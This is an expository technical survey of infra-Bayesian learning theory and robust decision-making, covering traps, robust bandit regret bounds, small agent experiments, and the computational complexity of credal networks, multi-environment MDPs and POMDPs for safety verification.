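Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each even-numbered bit it guesses correctly, and its two hypotheses are that all even-numbered bits are 1 and that all are 0. It can guess the first even-numbered bit at random and then keep guessing the value it saw. Under either hypothesis it loses at most one reward, whatever the odd-numbered bits are, so the class is learnable.

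An agent may also have a prior over its hypotheses and choose the policy with the lowest average regret. If the class is countable and learnable, and every hypothesis has positive prior probability, this policy learns the class. The agent therefore assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves unspecified, and it can still learn from data which hypotheses fit.

### Irreversible mistakes

Some classes are impossible to learn. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two environments. In the first, choosing A on the first move leads to the best reward forever and choosing B leads to the worst. In the second, the results are reversed. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and the agent chooses A with probability q, its regret is about 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, and a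 longer lifetime doesn't reduce it, because the agent can't undo its first move.

Learning theorists call such an action a trap. Each ordinary environment is also an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, so allowing partial hypotheses doesn't remove the problem. According to the essay, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there may be traps.

Positive results therefore assume that mistakes are reversible. Kosoy proved that a class of hypotheses is learnable if each has finitely many states and the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever nature does. A robot that can always return to its charger may satisfy this condition, but one that can fall down a lift shaft doesn't. The accidents that safety specifications most need to prevent are irreversible, so the engineer has to use evidence from other sources to rule out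 the dangerous actions before learning starts.

### The robust bandit protocol

The theorems with explicit rates mostly concern bandits, which are repeated choices between actions. The name comes from slot machines. A hypothesis M gives each action a a credal set M(a) of distributions over outcomes, and each of the T rounds goes as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action a.
2. Nature chooses any distribution from M(a). It may take the whole history into account and need not repeat an earlier choice.
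3. The agent observes an outcome o drawn from that distribution and receives the reward r(a, o), which lies between 0 and 1.

Let f(a) be the lowest expected reward that any distribution in M(a) gives. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy define the regret of a policy π as

max over nature's strategies of ( T × max over a of f(a) − E[ Σ r(aₜ, oₜ) ] ).

Suppose one route succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The second route has the best guaranteed value, an expected 0.4 successes per round, so the benchmark over 1,000 rounds is 400 successes. A learner that averages 390 successes against the worst strategy has a regret of 10.

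This maximin benchmark is more modest than the usual one in research on adversarial bandits, which is the best single action in hindsight. For some robust MDPs, regret against the hindsight benchmark must grow exponentially with the length of an episode, but this lower bound does not apply to the maximin benchmark. The maximin benchmark also rises if a more favourable hypothesis in the class is true. If "the first route succeeds at least 60% of the time" is in the class and is true, a learner with low regret for every hypothesis must achieve a success rate of nearly 60%.

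With finitely many actions, a simple policy learns any class of robust bandits. It usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and tries the others less and less often. Under a true hypothesis, nature can't keep the best action's long-run average below its guaranteed value. Any other action that the policy keeps taking must have an average at least as good, or the policy would switch. Nature may make a bad action look attractive for a while, but only by giving good rewards for it.

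A regret bound limits the total shortfall but not when it happens. A regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds averages 1% per round, but all of it may come from failures in the first few hundred rounds.

### Rates for linear hypotheses

A learner with very many actions can't try them all, so it needs hypotheses that relate the actions to each other. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one district drive to the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of trips is fixed but unknown, while the split between the two destinations changes unpredictably and may depend on the lights. A hypothesis specifies the expected total and allows any split.

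Her theorem requires four conditions:

- Each credal set depends only on the expected value of the outcome.
- Linear equations define which expected values are allowed. In the traffic example, the two expected numbers of trips must add up to a constant.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes at a limited rate.
- A vector of unknown parameters describes each hypothesis, and the equations depend linearly on this vector.

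The IUCB algorithm picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward among those that still fit the data. It repeats the best action under that hypothesis until the average outcome is precise enough to rule out many hypotheses, then picks again. If the rewards are as high as the guaranteed reward, there is no regret, because that guarantee is at least as high as the one under the true hypothesis. If the rewards fall short, the average outcome violates the chosen hypothesis's equations, and the algorithm can discard that hypothesis.

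Up to logarithmic factors, the expected regret is at most of order

(R/S) × D² × W^(5/6) × √T,

plus a term that hardly grows with T. D is the dimension of the space of parameters and W the number of independent equations. R measures the scale of the parameters, and S is smaller when a credal set meets the edge of the space of outcomes at a shallow angle. The average regret per round shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. If hypotheses that recommend different actions always differ in their predictions by some minimum amount, called the gap, regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

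The constants in this result are large. Kosoy gives a version of the bound for finitely many outcomes with every constant written out. With D = 2, W = 1, three outcomes, and R and S both at their best possible value of 1, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after more than 30 million rounds. The algorithm may learn much faster than this, but an engineer couldn't rely on the theorem for a robot that makes a few thousand trips.

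The restriction to equations also matters. Kosoy describes a family of bandits whose credal sets approach ones defined by inequalities. In that limit, every algorithm has regret of at least order T^((D−3)/(D−1)) for some hypothesis, where D is now the dimension of the actions. With D = 11 this is T^0.8, and the exponent approaches 1 as D grows. Many natural safety hypotheses, such as "this action succeeds at least 60% of the time", are inequalities. If there are only K actions, algorithms for adversarial bandits can still achieve regret of about √(KT).

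### A general condition for learning

Appel and Kosoy look for a condition that covers almost any class of robust hypotheses. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and co-authors had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. The coefficient is based on the idea that a good learner should choose actions that either earn a high reward or help distinguish between hypotheses.

Suppose the learner has a forecast F of what each action will lead to. For a random choice of action with distribution p, some hypotheses fit the forecast so well that the outcomes would hardly distinguish them from it. The coefficient is the largest reward the learner may be giving up under one of these hypotheses, if it chooses p as well as possible. Apart from a softer cut-off in the paper's version, the definition is

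min over p of max over M of { max over a of f_M(a) − E_p[reward under F] }, where E_p[D²(F(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

Here f_M(a) is the guaranteed reward of action a under M, and D(F(a) → M(a)) is the distance from the forecast to the nearest distribution in M(a), which is 0 if the forecast lies inside M(a). A forecast that gives exact probabilities for the odd bits is therefore fully compatible with the hypothesis that the even bits are 1.

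The learner still needs good forecasts, which the paper's algorithm produces by imitating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some money, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor profits on average whenever the forecast lies outside the hypothesis's set. The bettor's wealth can't exceed the fixed total, which limits how much error can accumulate. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared error against a true one stays below ln(2 × 1,000/0.01), or about 12.2, with 99% probability, however many rounds there are.

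Forecasts can be accurate in this sense and still overestimate the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7, the actual reward is always 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast never contradicts the hypothesis, but it is always 0.1 too high. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever forecasts overestimate the reward. Over 10,000 rounds, this keeps the total overestimate below about 470, or 0.047 per round, with 99% probability.

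Regret is then at most about 2T times the coefficient, plus the total overestimate. Leaving out the forecasting errors, the paper's upper and lower bounds on regret compare as follows:

| Coefficient shrinks as | Regret at most of order | Regret at least of order |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | No bound from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The upper and lower bounds on regret differ, but they determine which classes are learnable at a power-law rate, provided that good enough forecasts exist. An algorithm can keep regret growing more slowly than T^q, for some q below 1, if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, but no algorithm can do so if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power.

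For Kosoy's linear bandits, the new theory improves the dependence on the number of parameters from D² to D. It also covers robust MDPs that the agent plays in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. Up to logarithmic factors, regret over T episodes is at most of order

H × √(S³AT),

provided that nature can always hold the expected reward from any point in an episode to 1 or less. An earlier bound, which lacked this condition, grew as T^(2/3). With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and without the constants, the new bound only falls below T after 3.2 million episodes.

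The proof replaces each robust MDP with a weaker hypothesis that specifies a recommended action in each state and a lower bound on that action's value. The weaker hypothesis is true whenever the original is, and low regret for it implies low regret for the original, so the agent doesn't need to learn the complete robust MDP. These results are stated in rounds of experience and don't account for running time.

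### The first infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues tested their implementation on small problems in which the state doesn't change. On four ordinary two-armed bandits, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent when given a single distribution instead of a set, as it should.

In another experiment, the success rates of two arms could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees a success rate of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one combination of the ranges' endpoints, so some pulled the first arm. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the ranges would also choose the second arm, so the experiment shows only that an arbitrary prior can lead to a worse choice.

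The agent also played a version of Newcomb's problem, in which it can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1. The opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. Causal decision theory treats the contents as already fixed, so it recommends taking both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

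The agent chose the better policy at every accuracy tested. It could do this because its hypothesis maps each policy to a distribution, so the predictor's guess can depend on the policy. However, the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. The test also involved no Knightian uncertainty, so any agent that compared whole policies by expected reward would have done equally well. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* goes further in theory by treating Newcomb's problem as one that an agent faces repeatedly and learns about.

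The most informative experiment is the trap bandit. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The reported results are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. The agent can continue after a catastrophe, so this isn't a trap in the irreversible sense used earlier.

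The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm pays more but no probabilities for "safe" and "risky". The greedy Bayesian agent always took the action with the highest expected reward. Another Bayesian agent used Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random, with hypotheses weighted by their current probabilities, and acts as if it were true. Regret here is the shortfall from the best arm in the actual world, a stricter benchmark than the maximin value.

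| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
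| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior and far better than one whose prior was badly wrong. The agent with the wrong prior usually kept pulling the dangerous arm until a catastrophe revealed the risk.

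When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret in a safe world, so a median regret of 39.6 means that the agent pulled the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds. It could learn that the better arm was safe only by pulling it.

The misinformed prior was also an extreme choice. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% per pull, the higher-reward arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10p, where p is the agent's probability that the world is risky. This is below the other arm's 0.3 whenever p is above 4%. A Bayesian engineer who was unsure about the risk and chose a prior of 5% would have got much the same protection and given up about as much reward in safe worlds.

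Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds, T. The agent always takes the action with the best worst case and doesn't deliberately explore, so the √T regret results for other algorithms don't apply to it. They leave larger sets of hypotheses and problems with several steps to future work.

### How much the guarantees add

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees so far "pretty weak". The even-bit example, which helped to motivate infra-Bayesianism, may not need it. Solomonoff induction is an idealised Bayesian method that considers every computable sequence and favours simple ones. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that a version of it learns that every even bit is 1, even if the odd bits follow no computable pattern. The essay lists as unsolved the case where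 the even bits are 1 only with a certain probability. The 2011 result shows that a Bayesian learner can sometimes succeed without a true hypothesis, but it doesn't give a real agent the same ability, because Solomonoff induction is uncomputable.

The essay's main argument is that an agent can have low regret for every hypothesis in its class and still behave foolishly outside it. Suppose each observation of a 1 costs the agent 3 euros, and a pointless action costs it another euro. The agent's hypotheses are robust bandits. It takes the pointless action as long as the observations alternate perfectly between 1 and 0, and never again once that pattern breaks.

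This policy has low regret for every hypothesis in the class. If nature can't make a 1 certain, a long alternating sequence is very unlikely. If nature can, producing a 1 every time costs the agent 3 euros per round, which is more than the cost of alternating, 1.50 plus 1 euro for the pointless action. But in a real environment that alternates, the agent wastes 1 euro per round forever.

A broader class of hypotheses would include the alternating sequence but still miss others, and partial hypotheses do have an advantage there. Consider a sequence with a 1 at every position that isn't divisible by any square greater than 1, such as 4 or 9, and a 0 everywhere else. No model with finitely many states produces this sequence exactly, but a simple partial hypothesis can require every bit at a multiple of 4 or 9 to be 0 and leave the other bits unconstrained.

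Under that hypothesis, nature can produce a 1 at two thirds of positions, which costs the agent 2 euros per round. The true sequence has a 1 at about 61% of positions, which costs 1.82 euros. If the true sequence also led the agent to take the pointless action, the total would be 2.82 euros, so nature would choose that sequence and the agent would have high regret. Any agent with low regret for the partial hypothesis must therefore avoid this mistake, even though the hypothesis only roughly describes the sequence. A classical agent whose hypotheses are complete finite-state models has no such guarantee.

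How far this extends to the real world depends on whether an agent can store partial hypotheses that are detailed enough. The essay is sceptical and gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns. The agent then has good luck that none of its hypotheses explains, such as finding a coin. This wouldn't have happened if nature were as hostile as its hypotheses allow, so the regret bound no longer constrains what the agent does next, and the agent may touch the stove.

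One suggested remedy is a hypothesis that the stove burns and that the average loss from everything else is at most a set amount, but this average needs a time frame. Increasingly long runs of good and bad luck can exceed any fixed limit, and averaging over the agent's whole life would make the hypothesis depend on the discount factor, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow.

A commenter argued that the agent would touch the stove only to explore, and that a natural algorithm, such as one that follows the most optimistic plausible hypothesis, has no reason to do so unless some plausible hypothesis makes it worthwhile. The essay's author answered that this agent had finished exploring and had already been burned many times. The commenter then conceded that a regret bound alone doesn't rule out touching the stove, and proposed a stricter requirement, that the agent's policy should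 approach one that is still optimal when the environment contains a little noise. The commenter soon noticed that this fails too, because a broad hypothesis and a more detailed one can both be true, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both.

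## Which problems stay tractable as environments grow

Regret bounds are stated in terms of rounds of experience and do not cover the computing time between them. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. Whether a problem is tractable can therefore depend on what counts as the input.

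A warehouse model with 30 yes-or-no variables, each recording whether a certain aisle is blocked, has 2^30 states, or about a billion. With 40 variables, it has about a trillion. Robust value iteration takes polynomial time in the number of states, but each added variable doubles that number, so the running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The uncertainty set and the policy can also make planning harder. If an aisle's next state depends on its current state and those of two neighbours, eight intervals describe it, and 240 describe all 30 aisles for one action, compared with about 10^18 in a table with an interval for every pair of states. But value iteration still has to store a value for each of about a billion states, which takes about 8.6 gigabytes. In each state, nature can also set each of 30 probabilities to either end of its interval, which gives another billion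 combinations. As Nazeri and colleagues point out, a compact description of the transitions doesn't automatically make planning tractable. A policy that needs memory may also have to distinguish many more situations than there are states.

### Credal networks

A Bayesian network describes many variables without listing their joint states. It consists of a graph, in which arrows lead to each variable from its parents (the variables that directly influence it), and a probability distribution for each variable given its parents. A credal network replaces each of these distributions with a credal set. The usual task, called inference, is to bound the probability of one variable's value given observations of others.

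The difficulty of inference in a credal network depends on the shape of the graph and the definition of independence. Under strong independence, every extreme point of the joint credal set is an ordinary Bayesian network. Epistemic irrelevance is weaker because it requires only that learning the value of one variable leaves the credal set for another unchanged, so the true distribution may still change within that set.

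*On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) gives an example that we can read as a robot with two sensors. Each sensor reports "clear" with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and the robot stops if they disagree. Under strong independence, the probability of disagreement is at most 0.5. Under epistemic irrelevance, it can reach 6/11, or about 0.545, because the second sensor's probability may shift within its range depending on what the first reports. Epistemic irrelevance is the weaker assumption and allows every distribution that strong independence does, so its bound is valid under both assumptions but looser.

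The table combines their results with the standard ones for Bayesian networks:

| Graph | Bayesian network | Credal network, strong independence | Credal network, epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, predicting the last state | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree (at most one parent each) | Polynomial | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Polytree (at most one path between any two variables) | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
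| General graph | Hard | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

*Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) shows that inference under strong independence is NP^PP-complete for general graphs, which puts it in the same class as finding the most probable values of some variables in a Bayesian network while others remain unknown. A problem in NP^PP is a search in which checking even one candidate can require a hard counting calculation. Here the candidates are combinations of extreme points, and checking one means solving a Bayesian network. Thirty credal sets with three extreme points each give about 206 trillion combinations.

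One useful exception is polytrees of yes-or-no variables under strong independence, which the 2U algorithm, published by Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon in 1998, solves in polynomial time. If the 30 aisles form such a network, 2U can bound the probability that one of them is blocked without going through a billion states. Mauá and colleagues proved that both notions of independence give the same answer when predicting the last state of a hidden Markov model, so a fast algorithm for epistemic trees works under either. Under strong independence, an approximation scheme also handles graphs that are close to trees and whose variables have few possible values. Its running time is polynomial in the network's size and the inverse of the permitted error.

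For other networks, an exact solver can list the combinations of extreme points, or treat the choice among them as extra variables and use Bayesian network software. *CREPO* (2021), a repository for comparing credal network algorithms, also cites exact methods based on multilinear programming and approximate methods such as generalised loopy 2U, which extends 2U to graphs with loops.

With approximate methods, the direction of the error matters. A search that stops early may understate the true risk because it reports only the worst combination it has found, whereas an outer bound never understates it. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) mentions a method by Bjørnar Tessem that bounds probabilities in polytrees. Replacing strong independence with epistemic irrelevance also avoids understating the risk, and makes some otherwise NP-hard inferences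 feasible. However, *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) warns that the resulting bounds may be too conservative to be useful in practice.

### Several possible environments

A multi-environment MDP is a short list of transition functions, so its uncertainty set is easy to describe. Finding a policy is hard because the agent may have to work out which environment it is in. After some observations, any subset of the environments may remain possible, and 30 environments have about a billion subsets.

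Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) proved in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* that deciding whether one policy can reach a target with probability 1 in every environment is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve this problem with polynomial memory, but every known algorithm may take exponential time. The memory stays small because an agent that has ruled out an environment never has to consider it again, so the algorithm can deal with one group of remaining environments at a time. The policy may need exponentially large memory, so a computer may be able to prove that a suitable policy exists without being able to store it. With a fixed number of environments, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

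A limit on the probability of failure is harder to check than a requirement that something happen with probability 1. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) gives the example of a player who must guess which of two cards appears twice in a deck of three. The player may draw a random card, look at it and return it as many times as they like. After 11 looks, guessing the card seen more often is wrong about 12% of the time. More looks can bring the error as close to 0 as the player wants, but never to 0.

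Their algorithm approximates the best worst-case probability to any chosen precision. They prove that this value is the lowest that any prior over the environments gives when the agent uses the best policy for that prior. A small change in the prior changes the value by at most as much, so the algorithm can check a fine grid of priors. It needs polynomial memory if probabilities in the input are written in unary, where the number 1,000 takes a thousand symbols, and exponential memory otherwise. The earlier algorithm in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) needed doubly exponential memory. For an input of size 5, exponential memory is roughly 2^5 = 32, while doubly exponential memory is roughly 2^32, or over four billion.

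These costs come from searching for a policy. Checking a given policy is still easy if its memory is small.

### Partial observation

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) hides part of the state, as when a robot can't see round a corner. Every multi-environment MDP is also a POMDP in which the hidden part is the environment, which stays fixed. But in a general POMDP the hidden part can change, so something the agent has ruled out may become possible again.

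The general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether some policy achieves a required value over an infinite horizon. The approximate version, which allows a margin of error, is undecidable too. Robust POMDPs include ordinary ones as a special case, so they are at least as hard, as Suilen and colleagues note. Some questions that ask for probability 1 are decidable, such as whether the agent can reach a target with probability 1, but Suilen (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, notes that more complicated ones about infinite runs are undecidable for POMDPs. Those same questions are PSPACE-complete for multi-environment MDPs.

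Bovy and colleagues proved that robust POMDPs have an optimal value over a fixed number of steps. For an infinite horizon, an engineer can restrict the policy to a finite-state controller, which chooses each action from the current observation and one of finitely many memory states. Combining the controller with a POMDP produces an ordinary Markov chain. With a million hidden states and ten memory states, the chain has at most ten million states, and a solver can compute its failure probability. The engineer may never learn whether a better policy exists, but a safety proof doesn't require the best one.

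### A robust bandit that a computer can solve

Kosoy and Pathak identify a class of linear robust bandits with an efficient learner whose regret is of order √T. They call a learner efficient if its running time is polynomial in T and in the length of the problem's description, and its regret is at most T^(1 − α) times a polynomial in that length, for some fixed α above 0. Requiring only that average regret eventually vanish would be too weak, because a learner could postpone an exponentially long calculation until T was large enough for the running time to count as polynomial.

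In the tractable case, an arm x is any point in a ball (arms are the bandit's actions), and an outcome y is any point in another ball. The reward is linear, and a hypothesis requires the expected outcome m to satisfy linear equations

Cm + Bx + d = 0.

Nature may choose any distribution whose mean satisfies the equations. The learner doesn't know B, C or d. As in Kosoy's earlier theorem, the solutions of the equations must not meet the edge of the outcome ball at too shallow an angle.

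The equations restrict the combined vector (1, x, m) to a flat subspace. The learner approximates this subspace with an ellipsoid that starts as a small ball and grows in the directions that the data reveal. A simple version of the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each arm, find the mean outcomes that the current ellipsoid allows. If some arm has none, play it to learn more.
2. Otherwise, play the arm whose worst allowed outcome gives the highest reward.
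3. Repeat that arm for n rounds and average the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it. Then start again.

The ellipsoid starts small, so the learner considers few bad outcomes and is optimistic about each arm. If the average stays inside the ellipsoid, the reward was nearly as good as the learner expected, and little regret builds up. If it falls outside, the learner may have lost up to n rounds of reward, but it has discovered a new direction, which happens only about log n times. The learner never has to discover directions that nature doesn't use.

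Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about n + T/√n, which reaches its minimum, of order T^(2/3), when n is also about T^(2/3). The improved algorithm replaces the ellipsoid's hard boundary with a penalty that grows as outcomes move away from what the learner has seen. It checks the average after every round and moves on as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so it doesn't spend a whole block on a bad arm. This lowers the regret to order √T, which no algorithm can beat by more than logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, the two rates are 10,000 and 1,000 before constants.

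Choosing the arm in step 2 means maximising a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak use duality, which also simplified the worst case over a KL ball, to turn the inner minimum into a maximum. The resulting problem is non-convex, but it has only a fixed number of quadratic constraints, so a 2016 algorithm by Daniel Bienstock can solve it to high precision in polynomial time.

Kosoy and Pathak write that they proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly themselves, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then used their notes to improve the bound to √T. They also had AI models draft the proofs in the appendix, which they revised with the models over many iterations.

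### Small changes that make the bandit hard

Several small changes to this problem rule out an efficient learner unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt.

- **Outcomes in a simplex.** A simplex is the set of all probability distributions over finitely many categories. Outcomes such as "normal", "degraded" and "failed" naturally form one, so this affects many safety problems. The result concerns cases where the number of categories and the dimension of the arms both grow, so it doesn't rule out a fast method for three categories.
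- **Arms in a general polytope.** A simplex of arms is still easy, because the learner only needs to consider its corners. But a cube described by 30 settings has 60 faces and about a billion corners.
- **Trilinear constraints.** In the tractable case, the matrix C is the same for every arm. Letting it depend on the arm makes the problem hard even if arms and outcomes stay in balls. In the proof, each arm has only one possible mean outcome, so a wide uncertainty set isn't the cause.

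The proof for the cube shows what goes wrong. Take a network of points and links, and let an arm assign each point i a number xᵢ between −1 and 1. Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis under which the guaranteed reward increases with

Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², summed over all links between points i and j.

This sum is largest at some corner of the cube, where every number is −1 or 1. Each link between points with opposite numbers then adds 4, and every other link adds nothing. Finding the best arm therefore means splitting the points into two groups with as many links as possible between them, which is the NP-hard problem MAX-CUT. If the numbers had to lie in a ball instead, finding the largest sum would be a routine eigenvalue calculation.

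In this example, finding the best arm is hard even if the learner already knows the hypothesis. A fast learner would make it easy, because an engineer could run that learner in a simulation of the known hypothesis and pick one of its rounds at random. Since the learner has low regret, the arm it chose in that round is probably close to the best.

Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. Suppose each hypothesis names a hidden group of k people, and each arm is a guess at the group. The guaranteed reward is the share of guessed pairs in which both people belong to the hidden group, so anyone who knows the group can name it as the best guess. The learner doesn't know the group. Every round it sees the same chart of who knows whom, which fits every group of k people who all know each other. The actual reward is the share of guessed pairs who know each other, so a learner with low regret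 must find such a group. This is the CLIQUE problem, which is NP-hard. A program that gives the best arm for each hypothesis doesn't help, because the hard part is finding a hypothesis that fits the data.

None of these bandits has a state that changes over time. Kosoy and Pathak leave open whether their techniques can produce efficient learners for the wider setting that includes robust MDPs, so no result of this kind exists yet for an infra-Bayesian agent in a rich environment.

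### Outer approximation and abstraction

When the exact worst case takes too long to compute, a verifier can use a larger credal set that is easier to handle, but the bound will be looser.

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* compares two ways of doing this for components that vary independently. Suppose component A fails with a probability p between 0.2 and 0.6, and component B with a probability q between 0.1 and 0.3. The set of possible joint distributions isn't convex, because p and q are multiplied together. Interval arithmetic limits the probability of each joint outcome separately. The probability that both fail is at most 0.18, and that only B fails is at most 0.24. This method allows both probabilities to reach their limits at once, so B can fail with a probability of up to 0.42, although the engineer specified at most 0.3. PRISM's modelling language combines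 interval models in this way.

The McCormick relaxation keeps p and q as unknowns and adds linear inequalities that link them to their product. For instance, p is at least 0.2 and q at least 0.1, so (p − 0.2)(q − 0.1) can't be negative, which gives

pq ≥ 0.1p + 0.2q − 0.02.

With all such inequalities, the upper probability that B fails is again 0.3. A linear program can solve the relaxed problem. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) also uses linear programs, for abstractions whose transition probabilities lie in products of intervals. These methods make each update of a state's value easier but don't reduce the number of states.

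Abstraction reduces the number of states by merging them. Suppose 30 machines form a ring, and a working machine fails with a probability of 0.05 per step if a neighbour has failed and 0.01 otherwise. If the specification limits only the number of failed machines, the verifier can track that number and needs 31 states instead of a billion. But the risk also depends on where the failed machines are. Five failed machines endanger two others if they sit next to each other and ten if they are spread out, so the expected number of new failures in the next step is 0.33 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. The abstract model allows the arrangement to change at every step. The resulting bound holds for every arrangement, but the model can no longer be used to check properties of a particular machine.

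### Bounding the parts separately

If a warehouse has 30 robots with 1,000 states each, their joint model has 10^90 states. The verifier can instead solve 30 small models. If each robot's worst-case probability of failure is at most 0.1%, the probability that any robot fails is at most 3%, by the union bound. Each robot's bound must hold for everything the others might do while they are working correctly. The 3% bound can be far too high. For example, if the robots could fail only in a power cut that stopped them all at once, the probability that any robot fails would be at most 0.1%.

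When parts of a system influence each other continuously, the engineer needs further conditions. Nazeri and colleagues cite methods that use small-gain conditions, which limit how much a disturbance can grow as it passes from one part to another and back. They note that the benefits depend on the size of the parts, how they are connected and the specification.

A less obvious problem with combining sets of distributions is that the order of two instructions can matter when it shouldn't. Suppose a program makes a Knightian choice between 0 and 1 and tosses a fair coin that gives 0 or 1, and a fault occurs if the two match. Neither instruction uses the other's result, yet their order affects the probability of a fault. If the choice comes first, the probability is exactly 1/2. If the coin comes first, the usual model with convex sets lets the choice depend on the toss, so the probability can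 be anything from 0 to 1.

Liell-Cock and Staton's *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024) solves this by naming each Knightian choice and recording where the program uses it. The named choices cannot depend on the coin flip, so the probability is 1/2 in either order. An engineer can then analyse components separately and combine them with tighter bounds. But the tighter bound is wrong if the choice stands for a person who can see the coin.

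### Sampling and neural networks

Simulation doesn't need a list of all states, and the number of failure-free runs needed to bound a fixed policy's failure probability doesn't depend on how many states there are. But the resulting PAC guarantee covers only the transition probabilities used in the simulation. Simulating several members of the uncertainty set may reveal a dangerous one, but can't show that the rest are safe.

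Sampling is enough if the engineer can prove which member of the credal set is worst. For example, if raising a component's failure rate never makes the system less likely to fail, the worst member has every rate at its upper limit. The engineer can then run the simulations with those rates, and the PAC guarantee extends to the entire set.

Reinforcement learning with neural networks can handle much larger problems because a network generalises between similar states. Robust versions train the policy under difficult conditions, often against a second network that controls the environment. If the second network fails to find the worst conditions, the estimated worst case is too optimistic.

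A neural network can also estimate the worst-case values in place of a table. If each round of robust value iteration adds an error of at most δ in every state, the final error can be as large as δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An error of 0.001 per round can therefore grow to 0.1 when γ is 0.99. Using this bound requires knowing the largest error over all states, which testing a sample of them can't establish. The bound also covers only discounted rewards, not failure probabilities. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* criticises the lack of formal bounds in earlier methods that fit value functions. A fitted function could still serve as a certificate if someone proved that it satisfies the required inequality in every state.

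Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recover a guarantee by verifying a simpler copy of the network. Their method, Lexpop, handles a finite list of POMDPs:

1. Train a recurrent neural network, which has a memory, on simulated runs.
2. Extract a finite-state controller that imitates it.
3. Compute the controller's exact value in the worst POMDP on the list.
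4. Add that POMDP to the training set and repeat until time runs out.

A model checker can evaluate the controller because its memory is finite, whereas the network's memory is a list of real numbers with infinitely many possible values, so its performance can generally only be estimated by simulation. Lexpop did better than existing solvers on problems with large state spaces, though it still needs complete models for the final check. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) instead improves a finite-state controller directly against the worst POMDPs.

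The resulting bound holds for the controller in every POMDP on the list. The bound does not apply if the engineer instead deploys the original network because it scores higher in simulation.

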